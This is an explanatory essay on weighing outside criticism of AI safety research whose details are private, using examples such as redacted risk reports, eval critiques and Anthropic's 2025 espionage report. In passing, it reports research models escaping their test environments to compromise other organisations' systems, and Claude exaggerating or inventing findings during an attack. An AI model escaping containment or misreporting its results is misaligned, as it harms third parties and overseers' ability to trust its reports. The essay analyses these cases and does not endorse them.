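# How to weigh outside criticism of AI safety research when most of the details are private

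## What outsiders can see of private safety research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. A typical project tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or whether its safeguards hold up under attack. Universities and nonprofit institutes do some of this work. The companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier models, do a growing share of it, partly because few others have access to a model before its release. These companies publish some of what they find. Here, a *summary* means any short public account of research, such as an abstract, a press release, a blog post or a report on a model. The *full record* means everything the researchers hold, including the data, the methods, all the results and the internal reviews.

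In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Thorsten Holz argued that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. Shortly before, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had got beyond their intended testing environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) briefly describes the company's own three cases. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar's office listed questions that had not been fully answered, including which models and what period the company's search of past test runs had covered, and whether it could affirm that there were only three incidents. The public therefore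 has to trust the search behind Anthropic's count.

### The forms a summary takes

Papers usually give the most detail. Traditionally, other researchers review a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, but in AI, mainly to save time, most authors first post a preprint, a version that no reviewer has yet approved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Some researchers publish first on LessWrong, a community forum where discussion is quick and detailed but no one formally vets the work. Hurried readers often see only a paper's abstract, the single paragraph at the top.

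Companies also announce results in blog posts, and they commonly publish a *model report* with a new model, describing its testing and safety (many call it a model card or system card). California made part of this compulsory in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries when it releases a new frontier model. These cover its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because the law requires only summaries, a company can comply in full and still keep the underlying record private.

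Anthropic also issues a risk report every three to six months under its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The reports cover its public models and some that it uses only internally. Staff see a fuller version, and the company redacts passages before publication. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Even a long report can be incomplete, though. One entry in the contents list of the February edition, also titled *Risk Report*, reads only "Appendix redacted", so readers can't tell what the appendix covered or how long it was.

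### What stays behind

Developers often keep their test questions private, which makes scores hard to interpret because readers cannot know whether a model scored 90% on easy questions or hard ones. *Elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, matters at least as much. A model with one attempt and no tools may fail a task that it would complete with a search engine and a hundred attempts. Without the elicitation details, a reader cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try very hard.

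Outsiders often don't see failed runs simply because nobody writes them up. Suppose a team builds twelve versions of a monitor and only one catches the misbehavior it was meant to catch. An account of that version alone will make the approach look much more promising than an account of all twelve.

Companies can also keep whole models private. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 was one of these, although staff used it heavily for coding and other work. The public knows about it because Anthropic chose to describe it.

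Security research is especially hard for outsiders to check because people who find a flaw in widely used software normally keep the details private until its makers have fixed it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. The best evidence for this claim is the list of flaws, but publishing it would also help attackers. The company can therefore reasonably refuse an outsider's reasonable request for proof, at least until the flaws are fixed.

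METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 risk report, shows how much private material can lie behind a single public text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had seen five passages that were redacted from the public version. It also had a draft of an internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions it had asked. Restoring every redacted passage would have given outside readers only part of this material, because the internal review and the answers were never in the report.

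### Reasons for withholding

Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redaction (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy), but the list is not exhaustive. SB 53 allows developers to make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A realistic account of why companies withhold details would also include two reasons that appear on neither list: preventing the contamination of tests and protecting the company's reputation.

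A reader can judge some of these reasons from outside, because they apply only to certain kinds of detail. The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold a recipe, but it is hard to see how it could justify withholding the number of tests. Another reason is contamination. If test questions leak into a model's training data, its later scores may measure memory instead of ability. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found such leaks when it had one of its own models check a draft of the August risk report against internal documents. The risk of contamination justifies hiding questions and answers, but not how many questions there were or how the testers scored them.

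If a company gives a legal reason for keeping research private, outsiders can look up any statute it cites, but they can't read a confidentiality clause in a private contract.

Trade secrets are much harder to assess, since almost any fact about how a company trains its models might help a competitor. In November 2026 METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in it that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The published version kept the main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about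 the redactions, Pip White replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The stated reason is plausible, because rivals would surely like to know how a competitor speeds up its research, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of the missing passages were also embarrassing.

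No company is likely to say that it withholds research to protect its reputation, so the evidence for this comes from people who have left. One former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through drafts for unflattering implications. This is anonymous testimony about one company, so little should rest on it. The same person said that researchers avoid projects they expect to have trouble publishing, a kind of withholding that leaves no trace because the studies are never begun. Concern for reputation could lead a company either to play down a danger to reassure customers or to play it up to look both powerful and responsible. Transformer's article accuses AI companies of playing dangers up.

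The reasons given for redactions help outsiders only a little. Anthropic commits to disclosing each redaction and trying to give a brief reason for it, but warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". Outsiders can often check whether concerns about misuse or contamination could explain an omission. They mostly can't tell whether the omitted passage is a real trade secret or an awkward fact, and it may well be both.

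### Two ways of being wrong

Researchers who do private safety work have the full record and decide what to publish. An *outside critic* judges the work without that record. The reader must decide whom to believe, and has usually seen no more of the work than the critic has. When a critic writes with authority, readers can easily forget how little the critic has seen. A professor who criticizes a company's blog post may know far more than the reader about how such experiments go wrong in general, but both have only the same few pages about this particular experiment.

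Reviewers such as METR can see private material under conditions agreed with the company, an arrangement known as *structured access*. The conditions vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Seeing private evidence does not always resolve a question. METR found that much of the evidence redacted from its November study had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

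A reader who can't see most of the details may reject private work that later proves sound (*mistaken dismissal*), which could mean ignoring a true warning or discarding a safeguard that works. The reader may also accept private work that later proves unsound (*mistaken praise*), which could mean relying on a safeguard that fails.

METR compared the public account of automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR is right on both counts, readers who rejected the whole section because companies cannot grade themselves would have rejected a sound conclusion about risk, while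 accepting all of it would have made them too confident about the threshold.

Readers can't solve this problem by trusting or distrusting every company. Suppose 20 of 100 private results are flawed, meaning that their main conclusions are wrong. A reader who trusts every company will wrongly accept those 20, and a reader who trusts none will wrongly reject the other 80. Each reader avoids one kind of error by making the other as often as possible. To do better, readers need evidence that turns up more often with flawed work than with sound work, and a critic's objection may be such evidence.

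### Putting odds on a criticism

The *base rate* is how often something is true in a comparable group of cases. In the imaginary group it is 20%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If critics publish a certain kind of objection three times as often about flawed results as about sound ones, the ratio is 3. The ratio is 1 for a critic who would attack anything a company published, so the attack is no evidence of whether the result is flawed.

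Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% means one chance of a flaw for every four chances of none, or odds of 1:4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3:4. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns these odds back into a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

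Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose critics raise the objection against 12 of the 20 flawed results (60%) and 16 of the 80 sound ones (20%). Of those 28 results, 12 are flawed, or 43%. The objection more than doubles the probability of a flaw, from 20% to 43%, but the result is still more likely to be sound than flawed.

Whether a reader should accept or reject the criticized results depends on how bad each kind of error is. Rejecting all 28 would mean wrongly dismissing 16 sound results, while accepting them all would mean wrongly praising 12 flawed ones. If both errors are equally bad, it is better to keep accepting the work. Rejection becomes the better choice once praising a flawed result is more than a third worse than dismissing a sound one, which might well be the case if lives depended on the safeguard in question.

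The base rate matters as much as the critique. With a base rate of 5%, the same objection raises the probability of a flaw to only about 14%, while with a base rate of 50% it raises it to 75%. Two readers can therefore agree on how strong a critique is and still disagree about the research. The 20% and the ratio of 3 are invented for this example, and finding defensible values is the difficult part.

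A reader's probability estimates are good if they are *well calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated reader gives 43% to each of a hundred claims, about 43 of them should prove correct. Checking this requires knowing the outcomes, which may never become public when the research is private. Fields such as medicine are useful here because they have cases in which someone later opened the private record. Frontier AI may eventually have more such cases, because SB 53 requires developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted information behind documents published under the law.

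## Separating criticism of the report from criticism of the research

Bayes' rule needs a definite claim, and a published critique may contain a dozen. Critics often conflate the claim that a company has not shown its model to be safe with the claim that the model is dangerous. The first is a *reporting criticism*, meaning that the public account does not support its conclusion. A *substantive criticism* is a claim that the research itself is wrong. A critic can easily be right about the account and wrong about the research, so a reader should separate the two criticisms before assigning a probability to either.

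### Sorting the claims

A reader can start by splitting the critique into claims that could each be true even if the others were false, then ask what evidence would settle each one. The reader can check some claims against the public text, such as a complaint that a model report has no comparison with human experts. Others require public evidence from elsewhere, such as another laboratory's score on the same test. The rest depend on the full record, and a reader can't settle those however well the critic argues.

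A reader often has to split a criticism into separate claims before sorting them. For example, a critic might say that testers gave a model only one attempt and therefore missed what it could do. The report may well give the number of attempts. It probably doesn't show whether more attempts would have made a difference, but outsiders can rerun the test if the company has released the model. If it hasn't, they need the full record to check that claim.

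Readers can judge most criticisms of a report from its public text alone, but criticisms of the research vary in how much private information they require. For example, any reader can find a wrong sum in a published table, while outsiders usually can't see a fault in the testing software.

The probability that a result is false should be estimated separately from the probability that the published account fails to support it. In the earlier example of 100 imaginary private results, 20 are flawed. If the companies leave their reasoning out of the public account for 18 of the flawed results and 48 of the 80 sound ones, a reader of one of these 66 accounts can be practically certain that the reasoning is missing. But the probability that the result is flawed is only 18 in 66, or about 27%, up from 20%. The omission is weak evidence of a flaw because the companies often omit their reasoning for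 sound results too. If they did so for only 8 of the sound results, the same omission would raise the probability to 18 in 26, or about 69%.

### Companies' claims about dangerous capabilities

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use test results to argue that their models are not too dangerous. His main objection was that the companies usually don't explain how the results support that conclusion.

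OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It gave results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, meaning it was too easy to distinguish between strong models. OpenAI did not explain why it was reassured despite these scores, or what scores would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind gave only six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman observed that this does not make Sonnet 4 safe, since Anthropic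 thought Opus 4 might be dangerous.

Nearly all of these are criticisms of the reporting, and a reader could check them against the companies' reports in an afternoon. Stein-Perlman also made a claim about a model itself, writing that o3's results seemed to suggest it did have dangerous biological capabilities. The published scores are relevant to that claim but don't settle it, because a model might beat experts on test questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Settling it would require whatever else OpenAI knew, or a public trial in which novices worked with the model.

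He also called at least two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd. Outsiders can argue about a published threshold without seeing anything private. A commenter called Noosphere89 agreed that Anthropic's silence about its reasoning was a problem but found its thresholds "reasonably defensible", arguing that current tests are weak evidence of real ability. It is consistent to accept the criticism of the reporting and reject the criticism of the thresholds, as Noosphere89 did.

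The argument about cyberattacks is similar. Part of OpenAI's case was that its models did not do well enough at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep Research system scored 70% on them without internet access, and OpenAI did not state what score would be too high. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Since Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have done well, a fair inference from public text alone. He found Google DeepMind's conclusion believable, because its scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, but he objected that its published argument was incomplete without its thresholds.

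Stein-Perlman's second criticism was poor elicitation, which he could support with public evidence from outside the companies' reports. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman wrote that he assumed Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but acknowledged that there might be a good reason for it. Anyone can verify the scores, but explaining the difference would require details of how Anthropic ran the test.

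A conclusion can be true even when the evidence offered doesn't support it. Meta tested a model's hacking ability and inferred from the low scores that the model was not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, which showed that Meta's tests had failed to measure what the model could do. Yet Stein-Perlman also judged that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. A reader who concluded that the model was dangerous because Meta's argument was bad would have been wrong.

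Scores can also change a lot without any change in the model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman concluded that reported capabilities are, overall, substantially weaker than true ones, and sometimes massively so. His evidence supports the claim about some cases well, but the overall claim is harder to defend because he had also written that public information made systematic analysis impossible and that he had cherry-picked his examples of bad elicitation. The overall claim may be true, but judging it requires the full record. He was more careful in a footnote, where he conceded that some of the companies' odd-looking practices might be justified, or at least better than the published summaries suggested.

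The comments on the LessWrong version of the post include no identifiable reply from any of the companies. One commenter, sanxiyn, supported the charge of poor elicitation, reporting that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws and that some were being disclosed. This evidence was also private, so other readers couldn't check it at the time, just as they couldn't check the companies' claims.

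### The AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' systems. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate. The company also disclosed that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

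Security researchers quickly noticed that Anthropic's report lacked *indicators of compromise*, which reports of this kind normally include. These are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the fingerprints of their files. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that another organization that finds the same traces can infer that the same campaign has hit it too. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had given no indicators and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already had detections.

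The 13-page public report contains no indicators, as Beaumont complained, and names no victims or hacking tools. It also partly supports Beaumont's other complaint, because Anthropic wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. It is harder to judge whether existing defenses would have caught those tools without knowing which ones they were.

BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) describes researchers who went further, calling Anthropic's report "made up" or accusing the company of overstating the incident. Rereading the report can't show whether the attack happened, because the evidence is in Anthropic's usage logs and on the victims' networks.

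Calling the report "overstated" can mean several things. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) took up the best-known criticism, which concerns the estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work. Checking that estimate would require the logs and a rule for counting tasks, but any reader can check how Anthropic worded it. Anthropic mostly applied the figure to tactical work in the full report, but to the whole campaign in the shorter public post. The difference matters because Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the system was the framework that directed Claude, and that people had built it. The post therefore seems to overstate the AI's share even if the report's estimate is correct.

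The same checks apply to people who believed the report. CyberScoop's article opens by describing a breach of at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and only a handful of successful intrusions. At a congressional hearing that December, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack on US organizations. Anthropic had written only that the targets were in multiple countries.

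### What has come out since

Anthropic corrected one error the day after publication. Its post had overstated the attack's peak speed by a factor of hundreds, and Anthropic changed the figure from thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

In response to the complaint about indicators, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. He added that the company was withholding some of its evidence for blaming China.

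More detail emerged at the December hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath that the partners who received the indicators included other frontier AI companies. In a written statement, Graham gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. Graham also conceded there that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, which partly vindicates Beaumont. Graham blamed China based on the attackers' network for hiding their activity, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday and holidays. Members of Congress treated the attack as an established fact, but nobody at the hearing offered independent confirmation.

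MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of hacking techniques, has a detailed entry on the campaign that attributes it to a group with a likely link to China. Every technique in the entry has the same single reference, evidently to Anthropic's own report, so the entry adds no new evidence to confirm that report.

Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), which covers January to June of that year, gives better evidence of plausibility. It describes a case in which an AI agent did reconnaissance and moved through a victim's network on its own. Another company has therefore seen the sort of attack Anthropic described, which raises the estimated base rate for such attacks but doesn't show that this one happened as Anthropic reported it.

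Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) calls the 2025 campaign, GTG-1002, "suspected state-sponsored". The company had earlier expressed high confidence, so the newer wording is softer, though it is not a retraction. The report also gives outsiders more to check. Its case study of Russian espionage has a heading for indicators of compromise and cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of delivering malware. Readers can compare the two companies' accounts, which they still cannot do for GTG-1002.

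This evidence makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the attack. To do so, it would have had to lie to Congress under oath and give competitors fake indicators, which they could check against their own records. The share of the work that the AI did is much less certain, because that figure comes from Anthropic's own analysis.

### How critics and defenders talk past each other

Missing evidence is not enough to prove an error. The Stack quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who listed what a threat report normally contains, found none of it in Anthropic's, and wrote that the paper "smells like bullshit". The list is a sound criticism of the report, but djnn's conclusion assumes that a company with a real incident would have published those details. That assumption has some support, since The Stack notes that the security firm Volexity had published indicators only a month earlier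 in a report on other hackers who seemed to be using AI. But if Klein and Graham are right, Anthropic had the indicators and chose to share them privately, so their absence from the public report reveals very little about whether the attack was real.

Counting critics doesn't help much here either. Beaumont, djnn and a consultant called Kostas T all complained about the missing indicators, but they had read the same 13 pages. Their agreement confirms that the indicators are missing but adds almost nothing to the case that Anthropic invented the attack.

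Defenders make the opposite mistake when they answer a criticism of the report with "you have not seen the details". The critic is complaining that the details are missing, so private details can't rebut the criticism until someone publishes them. The reply is reasonable against someone who claims to know that the attack never took place, but not against Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CyberScoop reported that she gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had truly accelerated or how often people had to step in.

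Klein's answer was better because it addressed whether anyone could use the indicators to defend themselves. But it didn't help a hospital or small business that had no sharing agreement with Anthropic and wanted to search its own network. A company with good reasons for secrecy can accept criticism of its report and explain why it is withholding the details, much as Anthropic did when it acknowledged that its redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

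The table sorts six claims from the two disputes.

| Claim | What would settle it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not explain why o3's biology results were reassuring | Public text | Easy to check in OpenAI's report; no identifiable company reply under the post |
| Anthropic got a much lower RE-Bench score from Sonnet 3.6 than METR did | Other public evidence | True (0.21 against 0.51), but the cause of the gap is private |
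| Companies' reported capabilities are, overall, well below the true ones | Full record | True in some cases, unproven in general |
| The espionage report gives no indicators of compromise | Public text | True; Anthropic says it shared them privately |
| The attackers' techniques were not new | Other public evidence | Graham's testimony agrees |
| Anthropic made up the attack | Full record | Unlikely, though no outsider has confirmed the details |

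## How far abstracts and papers depart from the full record

Nobody outside Anthropic can settle how much of the 2025 espionage campaign its AI carried out, because the logs are private. To judge a claim like that, a reader has to start with the base rate at which full records contradict their summaries when people do get to see them. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety research. Medical researchers have measured it many times, because they often describe the same drug trial at several lengths, from a conference abstract to a journal article to a confidential report of about a thousand pages.

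A summary can mislead readers because it misrepresents the paper or because the paper misrepresents the researchers' full record. There is evidence from medicine about both problems.

### From the abstract to the paper

*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) covered 17 studies that compared biomedical abstracts with full reports. The median rate of inconsistency was 39%, ranging from 4% to 78%. Four of the studies separated major from minor inconsistencies, and their median rate of major inconsistency was 19%.

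These percentages cover different kinds of discrepancy. The 78% is the share of abstracts from a cancer conference in which the number of patients analyzed differed from the number in the later paper. The 4% matches the share of abstracts on orthopedic injuries that gave a different *primary outcome*, the result researchers choose beforehand as a trial's main test. A changed patient count may be harmless, but changing the primary outcome can make a failed trial look successful. A median across such different faults is therefore a poor measure of how often abstracts mislead.

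Eleven of the 17 studies compared conference abstracts with papers published later, sometimes years later. Researchers often present work at a conference before they have finished it, so some numbers can be expected to change. Li and colleagues found only one factor associated with more inconsistency, a longer delay before publication. All four studies behind the 19% figure examined conference abstracts. In one of them, Rosmarakis and colleagues (2005) counted a 10% change in any number as major.

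The other six studies compared abstracts with the articles published with them, so new data cannot explain the mismatches. The rates in these studies depend heavily on how strict the checkers were. Harris and colleagues (2002) searched 400 psychology abstracts for claims that contradicted the article or did not appear in it, and found them in 13%. Ward and colleagues (2004) found at least one deficiency in 61% of 243 pharmacy abstracts, but they also counted breaches of the journals' instructions to authors. Lehmen and colleagues (2014) found deficiencies in 75% of 40 abstracts on spinal surgery, partly because they counted the omission of relevant negative results.

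How often the conclusion changed is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a summary. Five of the conference studies report this rate: 5% in pediatrics, 6% in bowel disease, 7% in orthopedic injuries, 11% in food safety on farms and 35% in the care of mothers and newborns. In four of these five fields, the conclusion stayed the same about nine times out of ten or more, even though the details often changed.

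Nascimento, Ostelo and colleagues (2021), in *Do not make clinical decisions based on abstracts of healthcare research*, tried to leave out conference abstracts and still found rates of inconsistency from 7% to 98% across 22 surveys. Not all of these figures can be taken literally. Assem and colleagues (2017) found that the odds of a result being statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, were three times as high for results in surgery abstracts as for results in the full papers. Nascimento and colleagues divided 3 by 4, the ratio plus one, and recorded 75% of the abstracts as inconsistent. By the same formula, an odds ratio of 1, which means no difference between abstracts and papers, would make 50% of abstracts inconsistent. The original finding is more informative because it suggests that authors pick their significant results for the abstract.

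### Spin, and why estimates of it differ so much

An abstract that matches its paper can still mislead if the paper itself is misleading. *Spin* is wording that makes results look better than the study's own data warrant. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 72 randomized trials and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts.

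The 58% does not apply to medical abstracts in general, because Boutron and colleagues chose only trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. Researchers who have to explain a disappointing result may be tempted to dwell on a secondary result that came out better, whereas those whose trial succeeded can simply report the success. If half of a journal's trials were disappointing and the abstracts for the other half contained no spin, the overall rate would be 29%.

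*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 heart trials selected in the same way and reports almost the same rate, with spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. Reading the whole paper therefore doesn't protect against spin, although it gives a careful reader the numbers needed to notice it.

Two 2021 papers, both titled *Evaluation of spin in the abstracts of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, found much lower rates. Garrett, Koochin and colleagues found spin in 7 of 200 abstracts about quitting smoking (3.5%), and Faulkner, Polson and colleagues found it in 20 of 200 about treating obesity (10%). Both teams examined systematic reviews, which gather the existing research on a question, and neither limited its sample to disappointing results. Faulkner and colleagues also looked only for the nine most severe types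 of spin. People who review other researchers' trials may also have less at stake in the results, though neither team tested this.

Some of the variation comes from the judges. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out that it is not always easy to tell a balanced account from an attempt to mislead. In one of the studies that Li and colleagues gathered, Ochodo and colleagues (2013) judged 23% of 126 abstracts on diagnostic tests to be overly optimistic. A stricter or more lenient team could presumably have reached a different figure from the same abstracts.

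To estimate the chance of spin, readers therefore most need to know whether the authors got the result they hoped for. In medicine, they can often find this out from trial registries, which record the primary outcome in advance. Readers of an AI company's blog post usually can't tell whether the headline result is the one the team set out to find.

Spin also works on experts. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment, published in 2014, in which Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial abstract with or without spin, 150 in each group. Many of the clinicians had run, written up or reviewed trials. All the trials had non-significant primary outcomes, but the clinicians who read the version with spin rated the experimental treatment as more beneficial. An outside critic who praises private research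 after reading only a summary may likewise be responding partly to how well the summary is written.

### Press releases

A company's announcement of its own research is more like a press release than an abstract. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release did, which suggests that much of the exaggeration began at the universities rather than with journalists. The exaggerated releases did not appear to attract more coverage.

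Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the comparison with press releases from 2014 and 2015. They looked for three ways the press releases went beyond the papers: stronger advice, stronger claims about cause, and conclusions about people from studies that did not involve people. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, press releases about studies that had found only a correlation overstated the case for a cause 28% of the time in 2014 and 13% in 2015. The rate fell after Sumner and colleagues published their widely reported paper, but the samples were small enough that the fall could be due to chance.

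All these rates were measured against the published paper, so they don't count any exaggeration in the paper itself. They are also a reason to be careful with news coverage of AI research. Five articles that repeat a company's claim may add nothing to its announcement.

### Overstatement in machine learning papers

AI safety papers mostly follow the conventions of machine learning, where researchers have only recently tried to measure overstatement. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used eight language models to extract 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two major conferences. The models then searched the rest of each paper for supporting text, tables and figures, and scored every claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). When the models rescored the claims using the reviewers' comments as well, the average score rose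 by only 0.028.

James and colleagues showed how wording affects the scores by rewording one claim while keeping the evidence the same. The claim was about how a language model's internal representations move during training. A version saying the researchers "formally prove" the effect scored 0.85, because they had only observed it in experiments. A version that called it one of several effects scored 0.1.

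The method is promising, but it doesn't yet supply a base rate. James and colleagues do not give an overall proportion of overstated claims. Only two people checked the models' scores, on only 30 claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sample also left out every paper whose reviewers gave different overall scores. More importantly for private research, the models compared each claim with evidence in the same paper, so they could not detect a failed experiment that the paper left out. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

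*Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examines the claim that a model is the best yet. At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of papers call their results "state-of-the-art" in the abstract. Researchers usually mean that their model has the highest average score across a set of tasks, but a model can have the highest average and still lose to a rival on most of them.

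Oh compared every pair of top models, up to 20 models per leaderboard, on ten public leaderboards. A comparison counted as fragile if the model with the better average failed any of three checks: its lead had to be more than trivial relative to how much the lead varied from task to task, it had to win on more than 60% of the tasks, and it had to keep its lead when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. About 52% of the 1,702 comparisons were fragile, ranging from 39% on a test of general knowledge to 75% on one measure of forecasting.

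This does not mean that half of all state-of-the-art claims are false, because Oh counted pairs of models, most of which nobody had written a paper about, and a fragile lead may still be real. Oh also writes that the rates stay above 50% even with the most lenient thresholds. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures, in which four of the ten leaderboards are already below 50% with the standard thresholds.

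The three checks are still useful for safety research. Suppose a company announces that its new monitor catches more misbehavior on average than the old one. If the company publishes the score for each type of misbehavior, an outsider can run the checks in a few minutes. If it publishes only the average, readers should remember that a higher average often hides mixed results across the types.

### From the paper to the private record

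Drug companies write a *clinical study report* on each trial for regulators, with detailed methods and results. Doshi and Jefferson examined 78 of these reports, which had a median length of about 450 pages of text and main tables, followed by another 550 pages of listings. They are probably the closest thing in medicine to the full record of a private AI safety study, and companies have generally not made them public.

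*Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) compared such private reports, obtained through the German agency that assesses medical treatments, with journal articles and public registries. It covered 101 trials with nearly 70,000 patients and 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects. The private reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes, compared with 39% for the articles and registries together.

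Part of the gap arose because 15 of the trials had no public account. For the other 86, the private reports had complete data on 87% of outcomes and the public sources on 45%. Even data on deaths was often incomplete in the public sources, which had full data on 49 of the 92 mortality outcomes. The private reports had full data on all 92.

Information counted as "complete" only if it was detailed enough for other researchers to combine with results from other trials. But partial reporting explains only a little of the gap, because the public sources had no usable result for nearly half of all the outcomes. The private reports also had gaps, with complete information on only 57% of the quality-of-life outcomes. Even someone with full access to a company's records may therefore find that the answer was never recorded.

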